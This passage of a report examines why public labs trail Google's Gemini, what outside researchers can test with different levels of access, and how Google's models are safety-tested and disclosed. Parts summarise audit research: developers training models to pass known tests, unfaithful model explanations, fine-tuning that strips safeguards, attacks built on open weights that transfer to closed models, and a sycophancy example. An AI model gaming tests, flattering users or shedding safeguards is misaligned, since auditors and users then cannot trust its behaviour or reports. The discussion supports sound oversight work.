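Shortages of other kinds of data are more serious. Removing web pages from the training data hurt the test version of Flamingo four times as much as switching to public image-text pairs. Molmo2's developers lacked enough long videos and probably enough material that combines pictures with reasoning. Google owns YouTube, a possible source of video that no university has. Public models lag most on the tasks that correspond to these shortages, long video and exam questions about pictures. Scarce data is a plausible cause of the lag on those tasks, but not of a lag in describing ordinary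 photographs.

### Researchers and engineers

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings to follow 42,000 AI researchers for two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. They count every employer outside higher education as industry, including charity-funded institutes such as the Allen Institute for AI, so the share working in companies must be somewhat lower.

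Pay in industry and universities diverged most at the top. Between 2001 and 2021, the study's figure for the top 1 per cent, which is either a threshold or a typical level, rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The difference grew from about $0.3 million to $1.5 million a year. A sum equal to the Huang foundation's entire $108.3 million gift of computing time would cover the 2021 difference for about 70 people for one year. The pay figures come from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and they stop before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

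Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average and obtained about six times as many patents. The universities they left can no longer see much of their later work.

Departing professors are the most visible part of this movement, but the bigger change has been in where new researchers go. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year.

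Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, examined the careers of 150,000 computer scientists worldwide. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 61 per cent were working in academia three years later, compared with 47 per cent of those who finished in 2020. The share working at six large companies (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 per cent.

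In the same study, Miserocchi and colleagues found evidence that companies pick out promising researchers early. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare first-time authors who had similar scores and careers but different outcomes. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was strongest for students and recent graduates. Among students, men became more likely to join one of the companies, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track post.

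Universities may have more AI researchers than before, despite their smaller share, because the field has grown. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people who moved to the big companies published more of the most highly cited AI papers, even though their total output fell.

Training a large model also takes more people than a typical research project has. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and found that projects had a median of four contributors and lasted about four months. Flamingo had 27 authors. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people, though many of them worked on safety, products or data rather than the training run. Someone has to keep thousands of chips working together, restart the run when some fail, and prepare the data. A professor cannot easily divide that work into doctoral theses, and students graduate just as they become good at it.

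The companies' own AI tools may now be widening their advantage in staff. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) reports that company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public. AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, by the company's own measure. If that figure is roughly right, comparing headcounts understates the companies' advantage.

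Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns universities against a "compensation arms race" with industry and recommends supporting researchers at every level. That might be better for science as a whole, but it would not by itself produce a team able to train a frontier model.

### Could a public lab take a cheaper route?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. These companies could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. The essay concludes that all three together probably would not close a tenfold gap. Its subject is companies, mostly Chinese ones and developers of open models. Many public labs face a much wider gap.

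Epoch AI expects richer companies to invent better methods at least as fast as researchers with less compute, because new methods need testing, often at large scale, and companies spend most of their research compute on such experiments. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Scarcity may still push some researchers, such as an academic with four GPUs, to look for more efficient methods.

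In the most encouraging example for public labs, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that learned a method the day a model came out would need months to train its own version. Companies can also copy universities easily, because academics publish their work.

Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way to catch up and guesses that it could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3, but 62.1 on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 on the mathematics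 test but only 33.8 on the science questions.

A lab that distils a model for one test can look closer to the frontier than it is. Companies can also withhold their best models, and training a model to reason well usually takes a great deal of trial and error that distillation does not replace. If the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold saving in compute would reduce a four-year lag to three years.

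Training methods also improve, so the compute needed for a fixed level of performance keeps falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. A public lab gains from these improvements as well as from buying faster machines. If a company has R times as much compute as the lab, the lab can reach the company's present level after

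time in years = ln R / ln (a × h),

where a is the yearly gain in efficiency and h is the yearly growth of the lab's own computing power. Halving every eight months makes a about 2.8, and the leading public machines have become 1.9 times as fast each year. With a hundredth of the company's compute, the lab would need about 2.7 years (between 2.0 and 3.7, given Ho and colleagues' range). With a thousandth, it would need about 4.1.

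The formula assumes that the lab learns each new method immediately and has the staff to use it. It also assumes that progress in language models carries over to images and video. More importantly, the company uses the same improvements, so its model will have improved by the time the lab matches the current one.

Whether cheaper routes work in time depends on the goal. A hospital that needs a model to read scanned forms can wait two years for that capability to become cheap. But a public lab that waits that long can't study the newest abilities while they are new. The premise that no cheaper route will do is therefore probably true for labs that want to keep up with the frontier.

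### The case of the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The government-funded Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best example of a public lab that can compete. On exam questions about pictures, its InternVL3.5-8B came much closer to Google's performance than the American and Swiss models did.

This result shows that a lab can build a strong multimodal model without belonging to a company. Resources may still matter, because a government can give a laboratory what most universities lack, and China's has been unusually generous. Testing the resource explanation would require the laboratory's budget and number of chips, which the comparisons of model scores do not include. The result would count against scarcity as the cause of the lag if the budget was modest, but would support that explanation if the budget was large.

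InternVL3.5-8B was also built on an existing language model, Alibaba's Qwen3, so a company had already paid for the most expensive part. But Molmo2-8B uses a Qwen3 model of the same size, so the language model cannot explain why it scored 20 points lower. The difference must come from what each laboratory did afterwards, such as its choice of images, its reasoning data, the amount of further training and, in Molmo2's case, the decision not to use private vision models.

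The laboratory has not matched Google on everything. In the picture-swapping test by Hua and colleagues, the older InternVL2-8B lost 47.4 points, the most of any model. InternVL3-8B lost 30.3 points before Hua and colleagues trained it further and 23.0 after. Neither is a reasoning model, so comparing them with Gemini 3 Flash is unfair, but their results suggest that good funding does not automatically remove every weakness.

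A public lab can probably come close to Google if it has substantial funds, a permanent staff and a company's open-weight language model to build on. Most universities can download the model, but the funds and permanent staff are much harder to get.

### What researchers say holds them back

If a lack of compute were the main obstacle, researchers should say so when asked. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022, about two-thirds of them in universities.

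Ninety per cent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent of unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, while a fifth would buy compute first. Respondents had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 per cent had never turned down a project because of compute.

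Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in companies did. This measure can hide a large difference in compute, because an hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one several times as fast. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The survey provides little evidence about frontier models. Gelles and colleagues collected their answers before the release of ChatGPT, from fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 31,000 people on their contact lists. The respondents who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough in future, especially those in universities. The researchers write that a lack of compute does hold back work on large foundation models, but that this affects a small minority of the field. That minority includes most of the people who might build a public rival to Gemini.

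Using newer data, Hao and colleagues found similar GPU counts in university and company papers, which raises the same doubt. Of the 6,517 papers on foundation models that they reviewed, academics led 4,851 and company researchers led 1,425, so a shortage of compute has not driven universities out of the subject.

But only 13 per cent of the papers focused on pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Most of the others adapted existing models or studied how they behave. Of all the papers, 86 per cent were about language and 6 per cent were about computer vision. A study of published papers also misses the projects that nobody could afford to start. If a university gives up on training a large video model and writes a paper about an open one instead, the four GPUs it used will appear to have been enough.

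Both studies are good evidence that academics can do worthwhile AI research without a large cluster, but much weaker evidence that they could build frontier models without one.

### Do academics simply prefer other questions?

Academics advance their careers more by producing new ideas than by repeating expensive work. A professor might reasonably decide that a public copy of Gemini would add less to public knowledge than a new training method or a study of why models fail. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents wanted more compute but said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

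If most academics feel this way, the lag is partly a division of labour, and giving them more accelerators would do little to close it because they would use the hardware for other work. For similar reasons, some of the survey's respondents doubted that a national computing programme should concentrate on compute-heavy research.

But the respondent chose those projects because they avoided the obstacle. Gelles and Kinoshita explained their results the same way in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They said academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that needed little, and so worried about compute less than policymakers expected. They added that more compute might still help the next group of researchers and make new problems solvable.

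A shortage can therefore greatly change what a field studies without causing many complaints. People who cannot train large models learn to ask other questions, teach those questions to their students, and come to prefer them. Those who insist on working with large models tend to leave. In the CSET survey, heavy users of compute were more likely to call compute an important factor in leaving academia, so a survey of those who remain will understate how much the shortage matters.

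This explanation is hard to refute with a survey, because it fits whether or not researchers complain about a shortage. A better test would be to give some groups a lot of compute and the engineers to use it, then see whether their research changes. Switzerland has come closest to this test, since ETH Zurich and EPFL used the national supercomputer to train Apertus. But Switzerland may have bought the supercomputer partly because its researchers already wanted to build large models.

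## What can an outside researcher test without owning the model?

Anyone with a paid account can measure how often a Gemini model misreads charts, and a test on a hundred hours of video costs only a few thousand dollars. That access is not enough to determine why the model fails, whether it was trained on the test questions, or how it would behave on untested inputs. Answering most of those questions requires access that Google does not sell, and some require researchers to train their own models.

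### Six levels of access

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Does Google claim that its new model reads charts better than the last one? | Does the claim hold when someone else sets and marks the test? |
| Consumer product | What answer does an ordinary user get about a chart? | Did the model or a separate filter cause a refusal? |
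| Paid API | How often does a particular version misread charts? | Were the test images in the training data? |
| Fine-tuning, or safeguards removed | Can the model identify strangers in photographs once it stops refusing? | Which internal features does it use to do so? |
| Weights | Which internal features drive an answer about a chart? | Were the test images in the training data? |
| Training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Were the test images in the data, and when did the model learn to read charts? | Would different data have produced a better model? |

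A researcher who has only the published scores depends on which tests the developer chose and how it marked them. Those choices can greatly affect the scores. Molmo2, for example, scored 24 points lower on scanned documents when another team tested it.

Researchers can ask the consumer product their own questions, but other software sits between them and the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a filter caught a request, the model declined it, or the interface cut off the answer.

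With a paid API, a researcher can choose a named version and send it the same question many times. Google also reports how many tokens a model used for reasoning, separately from those in its answer. For video, some Flash models have an "agentic" mode that lets the model choose which parts of a recording to load. According to Google, the API returns a record each time the model loads something. These records give outsiders a little information about how the model reached its answer, but none about its internal activity.

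Google Cloud also lists prices for tuned models and for "Cyber Permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which, judging by the name, refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that it therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

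Researchers disagree about how to classify fine-tuning access. *Expanding External Access* counts it as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and source code. The label alone is ambiguous, so a reader of an audit also needs to know what the testers could do.

Google doesn't release Gemini's weights or training data. Outsiders can get the weights for Gemma, and both the weights and training data for fully open models such as Apertus.

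### What queries have revealed about Gemini

Several recent studies required only sending Gemini questions and reading its answers. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tried to separate reading a diagram from counting its parts by giving Gemini models grids as either pictures or text. When Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a program to count, it succeeded in 212 of 240 trials with text but only 41 of 240 with pictures. In another procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all 240 trials with text and in 14 with pictures.

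Most of the difficulty in those trials therefore came from reading the picture. Counting was also a problem, since Gemini 3.8 Flash failed all 240 text trials when it reasoned in words instead of writing a program. All these models ran on a "low" setting, which probably refers to reasoning effort, so they might do better on a higher one.

Making new questions is an outsider's best protection against a model that has already seen the test. The researchers developed their procedures on 24 grids, then repeated the tests on 96 new ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash, working from pictures with a program, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials on the old grids and 17 per cent on the new ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.85).

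*FinMTM* (2026) examined conversations about financial charts and sorted the errors in 1,133 responses from Gemini 3 Pro. In the low-scoring cases, the model often picked the wrong peak or date early on and carried the mistake into later calculations. It also tended to accept a user's wrong description of a chart. *FinMTM* attributes the persistent errors to the lack of any mechanism for rechecking the chart. Gemini's answers alone cannot establish this claim about its inner workings, because a model that looked again and misread the chart in the same way would produce the same answers.

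A model can get a low score without misreading anything. *DataVista* (2026) tested models on videos that present data, and it describes two failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro in which the model read the numbers on the chart correctly. One question asked for the rise between a low in January 2026 and a peak in February, but the model gave the one-year change printed on the chart. The other asked only for facts shown on the chart, but the model added a $2 billion revenue target from the narration. In both cases the model failed to follow the question, which a chart-reading score would not distinguish from misreading the chart.

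Researchers also use Gemini to grade other models' work. *IGenBench* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check computer-generated infographics. Gemini disagreed with human annotators on 12.12 per cent of the items about whether a graphic represented its data correctly, and on 2.5 per cent of those about titles. Mostly it overlooked mistakes in the data. A benchmark that relies on Gemini as its only judge may therefore rate chart-making models too highly.

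Each of these four studies appeared three to ten months after Google released the oldest Gemini model discussed here from that study. By the time three of them appeared, Google had already announced a newer generation. The delay in outside testing is still much shorter than the two to three years by which some public models trail Google on exam questions about pictures.

### What a video benchmark costs

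The cost of a video test depends mainly on how many tokens the researcher sends:

input tokens = hours of video × 3,600 × tokens per second × questions per video × repeats

By default, Gemini receives one frame of video per second. According to Google's *Media resolution*, each frame takes about 70 tokens at the default setting and 280 at high resolution, and sound takes 25 tokens per second. An hour of video with sound therefore takes about 342,000 tokens at the default setting (95 × 3,600) and about 1.1 million at high resolution.

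Suppose a university group has 200 half-hour videos and five questions about each, and asks each question three times because answers vary. Each of the 3,000 queries includes a whole video, so the input totals 513 million tokens. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, the output totals 6 million tokens. From 1 December 2026, Argon costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the test costs 513 × $4 + 6 × $20 = $2,172.

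The table repeats the calculation with other prices from Google Cloud. Batch processing costs half as much.

| Model | Default resolution | High resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December 2026 | $2,172 | $6,708 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, batch processing | $1,086 | $3,354 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1,098 | $6,696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $407 | $1,258 |

Google charges $0.20 per million tokens when Argon reads a video from its cache, so using the stored copy for every later query could cut the cost of the default test further, to as little as $350.

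Google claims that agentic mode uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens, but a test run in that mode also measures how well the model chooses what to watch. Costs are also harder to predict in that mode. TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded in September that the fixed rate per second applies only to the ordinary mode.

Many research groups could afford such a test. The default Argon test costs $2,172, about as much as renting a machine with eight A100s for six days at the Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote, which is about $356 a day. But most of the researchers they surveyed had no budget for cloud computing. A group with its own GPUs may find it easier to run an open model for a month than to pay for the Argon test.

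Some of the newest models cost more to test than earlier ones. The default test costs about twice as much on Argon as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the high-resolution test costs almost the same on both because Google charges more for long inputs to 3.1 Pro. Comparing four models with three wordings of each question would take twelve runs, or about $26,000 at Argon's price.

Long answers could raise the bill much further. Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one response, which would cost $20 on Argon. If all 3,000 answers were that long, the output alone would cost $60,000. Questions about a video rarely need answers close to that length, but tests in which a model works on a task for hours might.

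### Why Casper and colleagues want more than queries

The Gemini studies looked for errors and found them, but an auditor often has the harder job of showing that a model does not behave in a dangerous or unfair way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough to show this.

Outside researchers can test only a tiny sample of a model's possible inputs. Even a ten-by-ten grid of dots, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Researchers have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses.

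An outside researcher can use random tests to estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n. A model that passed 3,000 such tests could still fail once in a thousand uses, or 10,000 times in ten million. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and it does not cover attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

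Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers is not a reliable check, because language models' explanations often do not match how they produced their answers.

White-box access allows much stronger tests, especially with images. A tester who has the weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would push the model towards a mistake, then use the results to alter the picture. Without the weights, the tester has to estimate those effects by sending many slightly different pictures. Casper and colleagues also count fine-tuning as a white-box method, and cite several experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

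In their example, an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by changing its answers to suit each user's politics. By querying the chatbot, the auditor can compare the answers it gives to people who say they are conservative or liberal, but finding no difference proves little about other questions. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If the auditor finds none, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers.

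Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for attacks and fine-tuning than for this kind of interpretation. They acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that analyzing large models thoroughly remains an unsolved problem. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and could benefit from wider access.

Google has an interest in limiting outside access to its systems. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

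*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a better defence of black-box tests. They work on models of any design and examine how the actual system behaves. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when auditors need more. That position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because queries can prove that a fault exists but can seldom find its cause or prove its absence.

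### The risk of theft

The main objection to sharing a model's weights is that someone could leak or steal them. A company could lose its trade secrets, and criminals could remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose several ways for auditors to study a model without taking a copy:

- **A research API.** Auditors run white-box tests on the company's computers and receive only the results. The company has to choose carefully what to return, because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
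- **A mock model.** Auditors develop their tests on a substitute to which they have full access, then submit the tests to run on the real model.
- **On-site work.** Auditors visit a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar with over 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear sites.

Contracts and laws could hold auditors responsible for leaks, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

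The risk of theft is therefore a good reason not to send Gemini's weights to every university, but a weak reason to refuse all supervised access. Supervision can make an evaluation less independent, because the company hosting the testers may learn what they are looking for and influence which tests they can run. Such access is also rare. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to models' internals as highly limited and said that even black-box access depended on the developer's discretion.

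### Open models as stand-ins

A researcher who cannot inspect Gemini can study an open-weight model instead, such as Google's Gemma. Academics have long relied on models that companies release. After Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers on BERT and its variants at the NeurIPS conference rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Those researchers had the model they were studying, but anyone who studies Gemma to learn about Gemini has to show that the findings also apply to Gemini.

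Outside researchers can most easily test findings about behaviour, because anyone can check them on Gemini. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's weights to design them, then trying them on the closed models. If an attack works on a closed model, the result holds for that model however much the open one differs from it.

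An open model can suggest what kind of weakness to expect in a closed one, even without a check on the closed model, but not how severe it will be. Someone who had run the picture-swapping test by Hua and colleagues only on open models could have guessed that Gemini would do worse with pictures too. But InternVL2-8B lost more than ten times as many points as Gemini 3 Flash, so its loss would have been a poor guide to the size of Gemini's. Finding no fault in an open model is even weaker evidence about Gemini, which may have learned the fault from data that the open model wasn't trained on.

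Findings about internal mechanisms are the hardest to transfer. Suppose a researcher found the features that Gemma 4 uses to read the height of a bar in a chart. Google has not said whether Gemini processes images in the same way. The researcher could predict which charts would lead to errors with such a mechanism and test Gemini on them, but a different mechanism might produce the same errors.

A university's experiments on Gemma cannot settle how Gemini works. Even Google's own small-scale results did not determine the design of its later models. Freezing the language model worked better in DeepMind's small Flamingo experiments, but Google did not build Gemini that way.

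### Does an evaluator have to be a builder?

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging research quality and keeping knowledge transparent and reproducible. For AI models, this advice works only if people can properly evaluate systems they could not build.

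An outside researcher can run many tests, such as measuring error rates, comparing versions and checking a company's published scores. These require access to the model, good questions and sound statistics. An accountant may write better questions about financial charts than someone who trains models.

Experience in building models helps with other tests. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning depends on settings that developers may spend weeks or months choosing. A tester who chooses them badly may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the training failed. Builders also know where to look for the causes of poor results. The OpenFlamingo team, for instance, could inspect its training data when its model learned poorly from examples.

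Some questions about causes require new training runs. To find out whether more web pages improve chart reading, a researcher has to train two models that differ only in how many web pages they were trained on. Full access to Gemini would not be enough, because Gemini's training combined many ingredients and happened only once. Google's researchers ran such comparisons for Flamingo and for their collection of 100 billion image-text pairs.

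Universities can run training experiments on a smaller scale. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could train a small vision encoder in two weeks, so comparing three datasets would take about six weeks. The results might not apply to larger models, since the extra image-text pairs in Google's experiment helped its largest model more than its middle-sized one. An evaluator who wants to explain a model's behaviour should be able to train models of the same kind, though these don't have to be as large as Gemini.

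### Permission to test

Even a researcher with enough money and skill may be unable to finish or repeat a study if the model changes. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers need continued access to a fixed version. Google replaced Argon with Neon in its public line-up after five weeks, although Google Cloud still listed a December price for Argon. Once a company withdraws a version, outside researchers can no longer repeat tests on it, and a dispute about the results may never be settled. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep their own copies.

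Terms of service are another obstacle. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of Google, OpenAI and other companies prohibited much safety testing work, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, but reported no case at Google. Google offered a public API for Gemini and paid rewards for reports of security flaws, but it did not give researchers special access or promise to protect them.

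The threat of suspension can affect research even if companies seldom carry it out. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose less sensitive topics, such as testing text instead of images. That would leave multimodal models less thoroughly tested than chatbots. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already do such research, so it does not show how common the problem is. Marciniak describes companies' power to decide what research is allowed as a form of private governance, and notes that researchers can be formally free to study a system but unable to in practice.

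Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer researchers two "safe harbours". The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and usually keeping the details private for up to 90 days. The technical safe harbour would be a promise to try not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if a suspension happens. Universities or the American NAIRR programme could decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers.

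These promises would not protect anyone from criminal law. This matters especially for models that generate images and video, because producing certain pictures can be illegal even in a test.

OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Almost two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* described access as still dependent on developers' discretion, which suggests that the proposal had not changed the industry's general practice.

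A researcher's own university can also be the obstacle. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes an "authorization gap" between receiving access to an AI system and having permission to use it. Lavinda examined ten programmes that give researchers credits, accounts or computing time. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long the access lasted, and seven did not report whether recipients used it. In eight or nine, depending on how they are coded, the public terms did not establish that a recipient could start the intended work without further approval from an institution.

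None of the ten programmes was Google's own, though one distributes Google Cloud credits through Stanford. AI models helped code the documents, and the two rounds of coding agreed only weakly on whether recipients needed further approval (κ = 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

Lavinda also followed her own case. She had received 25 places on an AI service for a research team. Her university required a review of even free AI tools, so she asked for permission to use the service with public or unrestricted information. The university's system issued a ticket automatically, but 18 days later nobody had made a decision or asked her for more documents. A single case cannot show how often such delays happen, and the university may simply have been slow.

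## Who evaluates Google's models now, and on whose terms?

Google employees do most of the safety testing of Gemini models before release. Outsiders also test some models early, but only with Google's agreement, and the public learns of their findings mostly from Google's summaries. Once a model is on sale, anyone with a paid account can test it and publish the results, but too late to affect Google's decision to release it.

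| Evaluator | Who pays | Access to Gemini | When | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own teams | Google | Full | Before and after release | Google |
| Testers that Google selects | Presumably Google | Queries, with safety filters off | Mostly before release | Mostly Google |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | By voluntary agreement | Before release for some models | The institute, within its agreements |
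| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | By voluntary agreement | Before release for some models | The government, within its agreements |
| Non-profits such as METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize | Mainly donors | Mostly queries | Mostly after release | The organisation |
| Universities | Universities and research funders | Queries, plus the weights of Gemma | After release | The researchers |

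### Google's own teams

Google checks its models for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework since May 2024. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes precautions. For example, a model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings.

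These teams know Gemini better than any outsider does, because they can inspect its weights and training data. But Google also chooses the levels, designs the tests and decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google commits to involving outside parties only "where required or appropriate". The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged this version better than the last but called its governance section thin. It concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

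### Testers that Google selects

Google also brings in specialist groups, which it chooses for their expertise and lets use their own methods. In *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares the terms that companies offer such groups. It reports that testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had black-box access for three to five weeks, with the safety filters off. They began after Google's own staff had started using the model.

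OpenAI gave its testers less time, three weeks at most, but it named nine organisations and described what each had tested. Google did not name its testers. OpenAI has also published the confidentiality and publication terms that its testers accept. The Future of Life Institute's later comparison, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), lists strong external testing among OpenAI's achievements.

Evaluators' names matter because they let readers look up each group's record, funding and other clients. Google has also been vague about testing of its consumer product, the Gemini app. The AI Agent Index, compiled by universities, notes that Google mentions "external raters" who try to make the app misbehave but does not identify them.

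Google has influenced some of this work. The groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 regularly presented their work to Google's teams and received feedback on what to examine next. Such feedback can keep testers from wasting time on known problems, but it also gives the developer some say in which problems they look for.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because Google could train a later model on any it sees. In August 2026 Google tried a way to do this, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents as a means of building trust in benchmark results. The model runs on the questions inside an encrypted computing environment, which hides the weights from the testers and the questions from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute took part, according to DoNews' *谷歌推出全球首个AI模型双盲评估机制* (2026), a machine-written news brief.

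A university could use such a system to test a model without revealing its benchmark. However, the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*), which is one of Google's smaller and older models. Even with encryption, Google can still choose who may run a test.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publicly report its models' capabilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year led to a long dispute about whether Google had kept that promise.

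- **25 March 2025.** Google released the model to the public as an "experimental" version, without a model card.
- **2 April.** A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April.** Google's head of product for Gemini explained that there was no card because the release was experimental. This comes from a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.
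- **9 April.** Fortune reported that there was still no card, and Google did not answer its questions about whether the UK institute had tested the model.
- **16 April.** Google published a card, 22 days after the release. It did not mention outside testing.
- **28 April.** Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but gave no details about them.

Critics found the card inadequate. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called it meagre and worrying, according to Fortune. Dataconomy quoted Peter Wildeford, who argued that the card contained too little information and came too late for anyone to verify Google's public commitments. It also quoted Thomas Woodside, who pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

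Google replied that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Its updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) scheduled the next one for some time after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that policy, the public could use a new model for weeks or months before seeing the full results. The report on Gemini 2.5 came out in June.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside experts, including the UK institute, had tested the model. But it told *Time* that it had given the institute access only after the March release.

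For three weeks, the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most advanced model, while outsiders had only a spokesperson's word that anyone had tested it. This evidence is about disclosure and does not show that Google failed to test the model or that the model was dangerous.

### What Google reported about Gemini 3

Google was faster with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a safety report in the month the model came out. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model reached none of the critical levels but reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer one.

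The report includes some of the outside testers' findings. Those who examined chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to people with less training and sometimes made them do worse. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, but judged its answers too incomplete to help an attacker significantly. Google found both results consistent with its own.

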